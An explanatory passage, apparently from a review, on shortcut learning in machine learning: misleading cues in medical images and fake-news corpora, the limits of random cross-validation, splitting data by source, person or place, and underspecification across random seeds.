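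The swap shows that the model used the markers in these two scans, but not how much of the 0.992 depended on them. The model evidently used other cues too. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative scan, where shoulders tended to appear in positive scans, raised the estimated probability several hundredfold, although it stayed below 1%.

Developers can also look for cues in a dataset before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) did this with networks that each detect one image property. Sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative scans in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This test can show that a cue is available, but not that any diagnostic model uses it.

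In an interview with Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek advised that every institution in a study should collect both positive and negative cases, so that the source doesn't completely determine the label. The rate of positive cases also needs to be similar across institutions. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, both hospitals supplied cases to every cohort, but rates of 9% and 1% were enough to raise the held-out score without improving the external score.

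### Traces of an earlier decision

Medical images often contain traces of what a doctor has already concluded. For example, a surgeon may draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. If doctors mark melanomas more often than harmless moles, the ink predicts the diagnosis.

In 2019, Winkler and colleagues studied surgical ink beside skin lesions. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes this kind of failure in a network for distinguishing moles from melanomas. The network rated several benign moles as more suspicious when the skin beside them was marked. Its specificity, the share of benign moles it classified as benign, dropped significantly.

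This result is more informative than a lower score at a new hospital because it connects the errors to a specific feature. Comparing the same moles with and without ink would show whether the network used the ink. This would be stronger evidence than comparing marked moles with different, unmarked ones, since doctors may mark moles that already look suspicious.

Whether ink is a cue depends on which classes the dataset contains. "Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas" kept images with surgical markings in its data. The markings were probably less of a problem there because all the lesions were melanomas that needed removal. But surgeons may still have outlined the thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often, which would make ink a cue for the more advanced class.

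Treatment can also leave traces in scans. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, and tubes frequently appear in the NIH scans labeled pneumothorax. A network could score well on held-out NIH scans by detecting tubes, but in an emergency department it might miss patients who have not been treated yet.

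The machine used for a scan can reveal an earlier decision about where to treat the patient. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error on 6,254 test scans. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency scans with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they reviewed images by hand.

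These figures show that a cue was available within a single hospital, but not that the pneumonia models used it.

### Habits of the people who produced each class

In text, the cue can be a habit of the writers. News agencies, fact-checkers and social media users write differently, so a collection that takes its real articles from one group and its fake articles from another will contain those differences. (Crowd workers leave similar traces when they write examples for language-inference datasets, which a later section discusses.)

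Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text in 100 languages, to detect fake news in Urdu. The training corpus, Ax-to-Grind, contains 10,083 articles, about half of them fake. The real articles came from newspaper and news channel websites, and the fake ones from fact-checking portals and social media captions. The real articles average 35 words and the fake ones 117.

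Haroon trained the model on 80% of the articles and tested it on the remaining 20%. It scored an accuracy of 92.9% and an F1 of 0.929. F1 combines precision, the share of articles assigned to a class that actually belong to it, with recall, the share of articles in the class that the model finds.

The model then classified Notri-Fact, a second Urdu corpus with 6,711 fake and 6,677 real articles. It labeled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles (99.7%) as fake. Its accuracy was 50.1%, about the same as guessing.

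Haroon reports a "macro F1" of 0.005 for this test, but that cannot be an average over the two classes. A model that calls nearly everything fake in a balanced corpus has an F1 of about 0.67 for the fake class and close to zero for the real class, so the average is about 0.34. The reported value is consistent with the F1 for the real class alone.

Haroon attributes the result to the model having learned to treat long articles as fake. Articles in Notri-Fact average 160 to 170 words in both classes, so such a model would label nearly all of them fake. The reverse test fits this explanation. When Haroon trained the model on Notri-Fact, where length does little to distinguish real from fake articles, it reached 77.3% accuracy on Ax-to-Grind.

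The evidence for length as a shortcut is incomplete, however. Haroon trained and tested another version of the model on Ax-to-Grind articles cut to 50 words, and its F1 was 0.922, almost the same as before. Most of the in-distribution score therefore did not depend on the full difference in length. Shortening the articles did not remove the cue entirely, because many fake articles would now be exactly 50 words long and many real ones would be shorter.

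The averages may also exaggerate how well length separates typical fake articles from typical real ones. Only 10% of Ax-to-Grind articles are longer than 193 tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads). Even if all of these were fake, about 80% of fake articles would still have 193 tokens or fewer. A minority of very long articles must account for much of the difference between the averages.

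The critical test would be to run the 50-word model on Notri-Fact articles also cut to 50 words. If it no longer classified nearly every article as fake, length would be a much better explanation. Haroon did not report this test or shorten Notri-Fact articles to see whether the original model's predictions would change.

Other differences, such as vocabulary, could have contributed. Common words in Ax-to-Grind include "Trump" and "president", while those in Notri-Fact include "team", "match" and "film". Haroon also used a single random seed, so it is unclear how often a newly trained model would fail the same way.

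A similar drop in accuracy on English articles is hard to attribute to length. A model trained on the WELFake corpus had 98.8% accuracy on held-out articles but 50.0% on another corpus, ISOT, where it put nearly all articles in one class. Fake articles in WELFake average 893 words and real ones 679. But the model's input was limited to 256 tokens per article, less than half the average article length in either corpus, so truncation removed much of this difference.

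ISOT has a more obvious cue. All its real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and its fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers or Wikipedia had flagged. The language model and two much simpler classifiers based on word frequencies all achieved an F1 of 1.000 on held-out ISOT articles, but the language model trained on ISOT was 50.1% accurate on WELFake. The perfect score suggests that the model may have relied on signs of the publisher, but Haroon did not remove Reuters' characteristic phrases to confirm this.

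For both languages, Haroon shows that strong cues were available and that accuracy fell to chance elsewhere. The models probably used some shortcut, but the experiments don't establish which cue they relied on.

### Gaps in more recent medical studies

*Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* (2022) found that models scored best when their training data included scans from the dataset used for testing. The advantage was clearest on three of the four datasets. Under these conditions, models also outperformed radiologists, particularly on two of the datasets. A model might benefit from recognising which dataset a scan came from, while a radiologist looking for signs of disease would not. However, the comparison does not establish why the scores differed.

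*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically viable models one year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason.

Performance does not always drop sharply on external data. *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model* (2026) tested a model that classifies images of the larynx as low or high risk. Its AUC was 0.89 on 1,226 internal test images, 0.85 on 929 images from Greece and 0.88 on 150 images from Spain. Neither external result differed significantly from the internal one, although the Greek difference was fairly close to significance (p = 0.075) and the Spanish sample was small.

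This is evidence that the model works in more than one place, but the study did not test whether the model relied on a misleading cue. If doctors in all three places made the same changes to how they treated or photographed high-risk patients, a model could use the traces of those decisions and still score well in each place.

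## Cross-validation, and what changes when the data are split by source

If a developer randomly holds out 200 scans for testing, those scans may happen to include more easy cases than usual, and the score will be too high. Cross-validation reduces this risk by repeating the split until every example in the pool has been in a test set. But a cue that is present throughout the pool will also be present in every test set.

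A developer can instead keep all the examples from one hospital, person or region on the same side of the split. Splitting by source can expose some shortcuts that random splits miss, although it misses others.

### How k-fold cross-validation works

In k-fold cross-validation, a developer shuffles *n* labelled examples and divides them into *k* equal parts, called folds. Five and ten are common choices for *k*. The developer sets the first fold aside, trains a model on the rest and records its errors on the first fold. The developer then discards that model, sets the second fold aside and trains a new one, continuing until each fold has served once as the test set. The estimate is the average error over all *n* examples:

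$$\hat{R}_{CV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\left(f^{(-k(i))}(x_i),y_i\right)$$

Here *k(i)* is the fold that contains example *i*, and *f* with the superscript −*k(i)* is the model trained without that fold. Developers usually train a final model on all *n* examples and report the cross-validation score alongside it.

It is natural to read that score as an estimate of the final model's error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that this reading is wrong for ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear relationship. The procedure is better understood as estimating an average over all the models that the same algorithm would produce from other training sets *D* drawn from P:

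$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[R_P(f_D)\right]$$

The proof assumes normally distributed noise with constant variance. The cross-validation score depends only on the residuals (the differences between observed and fitted values), while the fitted model's true error depends only on its coefficients. Once the inputs are fixed, the residuals and the coefficients are statistically independent, so a dataset that produces an unusually bad model does not tend to produce a worse cross-validation score.

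Bates and colleagues also found that the usual confidence intervals can be much too narrow. Each example helps train some models and test another, so the errors in different folds are correlated, and the standard formula ignores this. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times wider to reach the intended 10%.

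Cross-validation therefore has weaknesses even as a measure of performance on P. For detecting shortcuts, the bigger problem is that it estimates error on P rather than on the deployment distribution Q. This is true whether the target is the error of the final model or the average error over possible models.

### Repeating, stratifying and nesting

Several variants of cross-validation correct real defects of the basic method. None of them brings in data from outside the pool.

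Repeated cross-validation shuffles the pool several times and averages the results, so the estimate doesn't depend on one particular split. Leave-one-out cross-validation makes every example its own fold, so each model trains on nearly all the data. Stratified cross-validation gives every fold the same share of each class, which makes the folds more alike. If a developer also stratifies by hospital, a hospital cue will be almost equally strong in every fold.

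Nested cross-validation is meant to keep tuning from inflating the reported score. A developer who tries 50 settings and reports the best cross-validation score will tend to overstate performance, because the best setting won partly by luck. The nested version runs a second cross-validation inside each training set to choose the settings, then scores the chosen model on the outer fold. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) cites a 2006 result by Varma and Simon that an unbiased estimate after model selection requires this nesting. (Bates and colleagues use the same name for a different procedure, which estimates the width of the confidence interval.) If the cue predicts the label better than the intended feature does, settings that exploit the cue will score higher on the inner folds, and the chosen model will also score well on the outer fold.

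### Five hospitals

Suppose five hospitals each supply 2,000 scans, and each scan has the two features from Li's model, a cue and an intended feature. The intended feature has a strength of 0.55 in every hospital, so it is right in 77.5% of cases. The cue has a strength of 0.95 in hospitals 1 to 4, where it is right in 97.5% of cases, but only 0.20 in hospital 5, where it is right in 60%.

In random five-fold cross-validation, each fold has 2,000 scans, about 400 from each hospital. The cue is right in about 90% of the pool. In each round it is the better predictor in the training data, so a method like Li's logistic regression learns to follow it. All five models therefore apply the same rule, and their average accuracy over the folds is about 90%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points. A single fold would also give about 90%, with a margin of 1.3 points. Averaging makes the estimate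 of accuracy on P more precise but adds no information about any other hospital.

Now suppose the developer leaves out one hospital at a time.

| Hospital left out | Average strength of the cue in the other four | Accuracy of the trained model (shortcut) | Accuracy of the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 0.76 | 97.5% | 77.5% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 60% | 77.5% |
| Mean over the five | | 90% | 77.5% |

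The mean is again 90%, because training produces the same rule every time and both methods average that rule's accuracy over the same 10,000 scans. A developer who looked only at the mean would therefore still prefer the shortcut to the intended rule. The problem shows up in the result for hospital 5, and a developer who compared each rule's accuracy at its worst hospital would prefer the intended rule.

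A low score at one hospital could also mean that its scans are harder to read. One check is to train and test a new model on hospital 5 alone. The intended feature is the stronger one there, so the new model would rely on it and score about 77.5%. That would mean the scans contain enough information for the higher score, so the first model's 60% must result from what it learned at the other hospitals. In practice this check is less decisive, because a model trained at a single hospital may learn a cue specific to that hospital.

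In this example, sorting the random-fold results by hospital would also reveal the 60% accuracy in hospital 5, but not if the model could recognise hospitals, as the networks of Zech and colleagues could. Such a model could use the cue in hospitals 1 to 4 and the intended feature in hospital 5. It would then score 93.5% on random folds and 77.5% on the scans from hospital 5. If hospital 5 were left out of the training data, the model would not learn to treat it differently, and its accuracy there would drop to 60%.

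If the five hospitals were a random sample of many new hospitals, the mean of 90% would be a fair but imprecise estimate of average accuracy over them. The standard error is about 7.5 points, compared with 0.3 points for 10,000 independent scans, because each hospital counts as one observation and the developer has only five. If one hospital in five resembled hospital 5, a random sample of five would contain no such hospital about a third of the time.

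Leaving out one hospital at a time also does not reveal the shortcut if the cue is equally strong in every hospital. With a strength of 0.80 in all five, the shortcut scores 90% each time a hospital is left out, just as it does on random folds. Its accuracy would then drop unexpectedly to 35% at a sixth hospital where the cue had a strength of −0.30.

### Heart recordings from five sources

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*. They combined 103,438 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, and trained four types of model to recognise 16 diagnoses and the normal rhythm.

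Random k-fold cross-validation consistently overestimated how well the models would do at a new source, whether the training data came from one source or several. Leaving out one source at a time gave estimates with almost no bias, although they varied more.

Unlike in the five-hospital example, the average estimate changed with the method. That can happen when models learn something specific to each source, which helps on random folds but not at a source they have not seen. A shortcut that works at most sources keeps the average high even when the data are split by source.

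The experiment does not show how much of the overestimate came from shortcuts, because the sources also differed in their patients and labelling practices. One hospital used a labelling standard that did not record the normal rhythm separately, so the researchers inferred that label statistically for its abnormal recordings. Some errors at a new source may therefore reflect a change in what the labels mean.

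*The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI* (2026), a brain-imaging study with 19 sites, used models to predict how much people moved in the scanner. The usual amount of movement differed between sites. A poor score at left-out sites is evidence against a single predictor that works at every site, but it does not prove that the predictive relationship is absent within each site.

### Splitting by person

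Many medical datasets contain several records from each person. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of what can go wrong. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten identical measurements.

If the developer splits the records at random, nine measurements of a person may be in the training data when the model classifies the tenth. The model can then score 100% by recognising people instead of the disease, for example by learning that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second is healthy. If the developer tests the model on people whose records were all left out of training, accuracy drops to about 50%, because walking speed does not separate healthy people from those with the disease.

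Saeb and colleagues then used a public dataset in which 30 people carried a smartphone while they sat, stood, lay down, walked, and went up or down stairs. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify the activity in each of 10,299 short recordings. When the recordings were split at random, the error was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When all of a person's recordings were kept together in either the training set or the test set, the error was 27% with two people and two folds. It fell to 9% with 30 people, and to about 7% when more folds left more people in each training set.

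Unlike in the walking-speed example, everyone in this experiment performed all six activities, so knowing who made a recording would not reveal the activity. The forest must have benefited from training on other recordings of the same person's movements. To study the medical case, the researchers simulated patients and healthy people and tested the trained models on ten new simulated people. Splitting by person gave an estimate close to the true error, while splitting by record gave one that was far too low. The difference shrank as the number of people grew, since more people are harder to tell apart.

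Of 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions, 28 split their data by record. Among the 47 studies that reported a usable accuracy, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13% for those that split by person. The studies addressed different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

Researchers still split data without grouping related examples. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies that classified photographs of waste. Twenty did no grouping, nine did not describe their split, and none kept all the photographs of one object on the same side of the split.

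Splitting by record is not always a mistake. Saeb and colleagues distinguish between diagnosing new people and predicting the future condition of someone whose earlier records are available. For the second task, the training data should include that person, and the developer should split by time instead. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of small drones, makes the general point that cross-validation estimates performance for a specified way of resampling, not a universal property of the model.

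### Leakage and shortcuts

Researchers usually describe the problem with random splits of repeated records as leakage, meaning that information about the test cases reaches the model during development although it would not be available in use. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) lists three main forms in image data: identical or nearly identical images on both sides of a split, different images of the same patient on both sides, and the use of test data to choose or tune a model.

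Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines, according to *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026). Leakage and shortcut learning are different faults, and removing one does not remove the other.

Leakage makes the held-out score an inaccurate estimate of performance on P, because the model has an advantage on these test cases that it would not have on fresh ones from the same source. With a shortcut, the score can be accurate for P and misleading only for Q. A developer could distinguish leakage from a shortcut by collecting new cases from the same source in the same way, with no overlap in patients. A score inflated by leakage would drop, whereas a model that relies on a shortcut would score as well as before.

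A shortcut can still work on the test set when no patient has scans in both the training and test sets, as happened in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. The same could happen with the brain-tumour collection, because almost all its images without tumours come from one source. A model could still separate the classes by recognising the source, even if a developer removed every duplicate and split the data by patient.

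Splitting by source would help little with such a collection. If one source supplied all the healthy cases and another all the tumours, holding out either source would leave only one class in the training set.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) uses a broader definition of leakage, which includes cases where a mixed split lets a model exploit the signature of a hospital or device. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new draw from P. If P produces further recordings from the same 30 people, the 2% error in the smartphone experiment is a fair estimate. If P produces recordings from new people, the dataset contains 30 independent draws rather than 10,299, and a random split of the records breaks the assumption of independence. A developer has to decide which P they mean before they can judge whether a score is accurate.

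Splitting the data by person changes the test, but a model trained on the same records can still learn to recognise people. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (2017), where Little, Varoquaux and colleagues discuss the work of Saeb and colleagues, Little calls the confounding of identity with diagnosis an important problem that splitting by person "does not fix".

Splitting by person also does not remove cues that people share. Suppose all the patients in a study used a phone supplied by the clinic and all the healthy volunteers used their own. Every fold would contain data from both kinds of phone, and a model that recognised the clinic's phone would score well on people who were not in its training data.

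*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) describes a permutation test by Chaibub Neto and colleagues that measures how much a model relies on identity. The researcher shuffles the diagnoses among people, giving all of a person's records the same diagnosis, then trains and tests the model again with records split at random. The diagnoses now have no connection with disease, so accuracy above chance must come from recognising people. The test would not detect that a model relies on the clinic's phone, because the shuffled diagnoses no longer match the phones.

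### Splitting by place

Geographical data has no natural groups like people or hospitals, but nearby places tend to resemble each other, which ecologists call spatial autocorrelation. If a developer splits the locations at random, most test locations will have training locations nearby.

*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) traces the confidence in random splits to Mervyn Stone, who in 1974 described a cautious statistician who sets aside a random part of the sample, then "plays without inhibition with what's left", relying on the hidden part for an unbiased judgment. The paper objects that a random part is not independent of the rest when the data are structured in these ways. It recommends block cross-validation, which holds out whole regions, periods, groups or branches of an evolutionary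 tree.

The reasoning of Roberts and colleagues closely matches the earlier account of shortcuts. Suppose a lizard species spread slowly through a chain of islands from a single starting point. That history determines where the lizard lives, but climate also varies from island to island, so a model can use climate to reproduce the pattern even if climate has no effect on the lizard. The model does well on random folds because they preserve the link between climate and history, but it may fail on another group of islands. They call this overfitting, although a random held-out set does not reveal it.

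To test blocked cross-validation, Roberts and colleagues simulated 100 landscapes in which four environmental variables determined the abundance of a species. They trained a random forest on each landscape and measured its true error on the other 99. Random folds greatly underestimated this error, while spatial blocks came considerably closer. Blocked splits nearly always give higher error estimates, so the comparison with the true error was needed to check whether those estimates were also more accurate. They acknowledge that few studies had done this check.

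They found a similar pattern in real animals when they modelled the habitat choices of 43 female elk in Canada from satellite tracking. Performance looked outstanding with random folds, which put some positions of every elk in both the training and test data. When they held out whole elk, average performance was notably lower and varied much more between folds. Keeping elk with overlapping home ranges in the same fold did not lower performance further, which suggests that holding out individuals was enough.

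In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton, Mortier and colleagues applied the idea to maps of forest biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare, which researchers use to estimate how much carbon forests store. Their data came from inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries. They trained a random forest to predict biomass for squares one kilometre wide from 9 satellite measurements and 27 climate, terrain and soil variables.

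They tested it first with ten random folds and then with 44 spatial clusters, each at most 150 kilometres across. R², here the squared correlation between predicted and observed biomass, ranges from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect linear relationship).

| Method | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, random 10-fold | 0.53 | 56.5 (19%) |
| Random forest, spatial 44-fold | 0.14 | 77.5 (26%) |
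| Predicting the average everywhere | none | 82 (27.7%) |

The model seemed to explain more than half the variation in biomass when tested on random folds, but on spatial folds it was barely better than predicting the average for every square.

Ploton and colleagues then tested squares one at a time, removing all training squares within a chosen distance of the test square. With none removed, R² was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 kilometres away, and to almost zero beyond 100 kilometres. This decline matches the range of about 120 kilometres over which biomass itself is correlated.

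The researchers also investigated what the model had learned. A second random forest, which received only the coordinates of each square, performed about as well as the first at every distance. The satellite and environmental variables also predicted a square's position with a typical error of about 25 kilometres. The model had probably used these variables to estimate where a square was and then predicted a biomass similar to that of its neighbours. These two results, together with the loss of the score when nearby squares were excluded, are good evidence for this explanation.

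The same researchers re-examined a global map of soil nematodes (microscopic worms). Its creators had reported an R² of 0.86 with random folds. A model that used only coordinates reached 0.8, so the high score is weak evidence that the map's 73 predictors explain where the worms live.

### The case against spatial cross-validation

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reject this approach in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. A map's accuracy is its average accuracy over all its locations, many of which may be close to a training location. Spatial cross-validation tests only distant locations, so it measures performance on a harder task than predicting the whole map. Holding out a region can also remove a whole type of environment from the training data, so that the model is tested on conditions it was not trained on.

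They tested the claim on part of the Amazon basin, where they treated an existing biomass map as the truth so they could calculate any model's real error. For each of three sampling designs, they drew 500 training samples of 500 squares each. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training squares were spread over the whole area, either at random or on a regular grid, but too optimistic when they were clustered. Both forms of spatial cross-validation were too pessimistic under all three designs.

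The "true" biomass in this experiment came from a model that had used satellite data, so the sizes of the errors may be different for biomass measured on the ground. The direction of the bias is more convincing because it follows from testing only distant squares.

They prefer a probability sample, in which every location on the map has a known, non-zero chance of selection. In the simplest version, the researcher picks locations at random from the whole map, measures them and compares the results with the predictions. Such a sample gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy even if some test locations lie next to training locations, because it represents the places where people will use the map. In the terms used earlier, it is a random sample from Q, so a bound like Hoeffding's applies to the error on Q. The sample would not reveal whether the model relies on location, but that does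 not matter for estimating the accuracy of this one map.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The inventories in central Africa were concentrated in dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues found that random cross-validation is too optimistic for clustered data. Their objection to spatial cross-validation applies most strongly to well-covered areas. Roberts and colleagues had also warned that blocks can force a model to extrapolate, and they accepted random folds for predictions within the same places or groups.

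The dispute is largely about Q. When a model is used to map a densely sampled region, a location cue remains useful, and penalising the model for relying on it gives the wrong answer. The cue is useless in a region with no samples, but random folds do not reveal this.

### Matching the split to the use

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, propose choosing the folds to match the intended use. Their method first measures how far each location on the map is from its nearest training location. It then forms folds so that the distances between test and training locations have a similar distribution. The result resembles random cross-validation for areas that the training locations cover well, and spatial cross-validation for areas far from them.

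They repeated the Amazon experiment with four arrangements of the training data, ranging from an even spread to a separate region. The matched folds gave reliable error estimates for three of the four. In the fourth, where the model had to make predictions for an entirely separate region, their estimates were still too optimistic, as were those from ordinary spatial cross-validation. Some conditions in that region did not occur in the training data, so no split of that data could reproduce them.

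*Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev, 2025) also suggests that a well-chosen split is only a rough guide to performance on new data. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev modelled where one species of small flowering plant grows in Norway and Sweden, using data from 2003 to 2018, and compared several kinds of fold with a test on data from 1994 to 2002. Even for the best kinds of fold, cross-validation results correlated with results for the earlier period at only about 0.5.

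For predictions outside the sampled conditions, Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend limiting both the map and its stated accuracy to an "area of applicability", where the inputs are similar enough to those in the training data. This protects against unfamiliar inputs, but not against a familiar cue whose meaning has changed. The two-feature model has only four possible inputs, and all of them occur in training, so every case from a hospital where the cue had reversed would pass a check for unfamiliar inputs.

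## Choosing between models by their held-out score

Developers usually train many models, varying the architecture, settings and length of training, and keep the one that scores best on held-out examples. These examples form the validation set, which usually comes from the same random split of the data as the test set. A shortcut cue in that data can therefore affect both which model the developers keep and the score they report for it.

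When the cue predicts the label better than the intended feature does, as in Li's main example, models that rely on the cue get higher validation scores. It is harder to predict which model will be selected when a model can score equally well with or without the cue.

### Ties

Suppose the intended feature and the cue in Li's model both have a strength of 0.55, so each is right in 77.5% of cases from P. They disagree in about 35% of cases, and each is then right half the time, so a rule that follows either one in those cases has an error of 22.5% on P. If the cue's strength changes to −0.30 in use, the rule that follows the intended feature still errs in 22.5% of cases, while the rule that follows the cue errs in 65%. Because the two rules have the same expected error on P, choosing between them by their score on a validation set drawn from P is a matter of chance.

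D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. This is a problem when the models behave differently on data from other distributions. One of them may follow the intended rule, but a procedure that uses only the score on P has no basis for choosing it over the others.

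Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β per day and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts are enough to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 4.5% in the second.

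D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fitted the same early data equally well but predicted peaks differing by orders of magnitude. Which pair the fitting algorithm returned depended on its starting guess for D.

### Cues that raise the score and cues that leave it unchanged

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from a "structural" one, in which a model needs the cue to get the best possible score on P. Their example is surgical ink beside skin lesions. The doctor who drew the marks may have known things about the patient that the photograph does not show. The most accurate model on P therefore must use the ink, and developers who want a model to ignore it must accept a lower held-out score.

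In an underspecified problem, a model can achieve the best score using only the intended features. Stars and moons is such a problem, so avoiding the shortcut there does not reduce accuracy on P.

The two kinds of failure should look different when developers train the same model again. If the cue raises the held-out score, every well-trained model should use it and fail in the same way. If the cue doesn't change the score, arbitrary details of training may decide how much each model relies on it, so the models may fail in different ways.

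However, a shared failure does not prove that the cue raised the score. When two rules score equally well, a training algorithm may consistently arrive at the same one, perhaps because it is easier to learn. All the retrained models would then use the same shortcut, even though a better rule would have scored just as well.

### Changing only the random seed

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a neural network, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly with different seeds, checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal, and then tested the models on other data. They looked for large variation that the held-out scores did not predict and that reflected systematic differences between models rather than noise.

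They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet. Accuracy on the standard held-out images was 75.9% ± 0.11. They also trained 30 copies of a much larger network, BiT, from a single pretrained starting point, varying the seed and how they initialized the new weights. They tested both groups on artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

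| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy | Standard deviation, points | BiT, mean accuracy | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

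For ResNet-50, accuracy varied about 22 times as much on pixelated pictures as on standard ones, and six or seven times as much on pictures with blur or altered contrast. Accuracy on standard pictures correlated only weakly with accuracy on corrupted ones, and the confidence interval for every correlation included zero.

Choosing the seed with the highest held-out score would have been little better than choosing at random. The ResNet-50 accuracies on standard ImageNet varied about as much as they would if the same errors were scattered randomly among the 50 models (p = 0.203). On ObjectNet they varied more than random scatter would explain (p = 0.002), so some models really were better than others there.

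But the seed explains little of the average fall in accuracy. ResNet-50 lost 50 points between standard ImageNet and ObjectNet, while the standard deviation between the 50 copies was only 0.2 points, so whatever made ObjectNet hard affected them all about equally. Changing the seed produces only some of the models that could tie on the held-out score, so these figures may understate how much tied models can differ.

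A blurred picture is harder to classify by any rule, so the results on corrupted pictures also do not show that the models used different shortcuts. A test on language models gives more direct evidence. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a network that learns from large amounts of text, five times with different random seeds. They then trained each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the ratings of the 100 resulting models correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90.

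The researchers measured whether each model rated a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between this tendency and the actual share of women in each profession was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, so models with similar test scores relied on gender to very different degrees. Test scores predicted this reliance poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.21 and a confidence interval that reached zero.

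They found a similar pattern when the models had to decide which person a pronoun referred to. Test accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

The evidence from medical images is more mixed. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random weights at the start of their final training. Their AUCs varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and a test suggested that the smaller number of these pictures did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). Ten networks for skin conditions also differed in accuracy within groups of patients with the same skin type. Sampling noise could explain the variation in three of the four groups tested. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, and D'Amour and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

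### A thousand genetic risk scores

Ties also occur in simple models. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects the trait. Researchers usually group such variants into clusters and use one from each.

D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores to predict pressure inside the eye, choosing different variants from the clusters each time. They fitted the scores to data from mostly British participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, and tested them on other British participants and on a group they label "non-British". The scores performed about equally well on the British test data, but their performance varied far more on the non-British data.

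The scores' rankings in the two groups were barely related. Their Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.135. The variants chosen by a popular software tool did slightly better than randomly chosen ones on the British test data, but no better on the non-British data.

A plausible explanation is that a non-causal variant may occur together with the causal one in one population but separately in another, so it would be a useful cue only in the first. The experiment shows that the choice of variants matters, but not which scores used causal variants.

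### Choosing settings for an unseen domain

In domain generalisation, researchers train a model on data from several sources, called domains, and test it on a domain that they left out. They must choose the model's settings without seeing the test domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) argues that an algorithm is incomplete until its designers specify how to make this choice, because every method of choosing relies on an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains.

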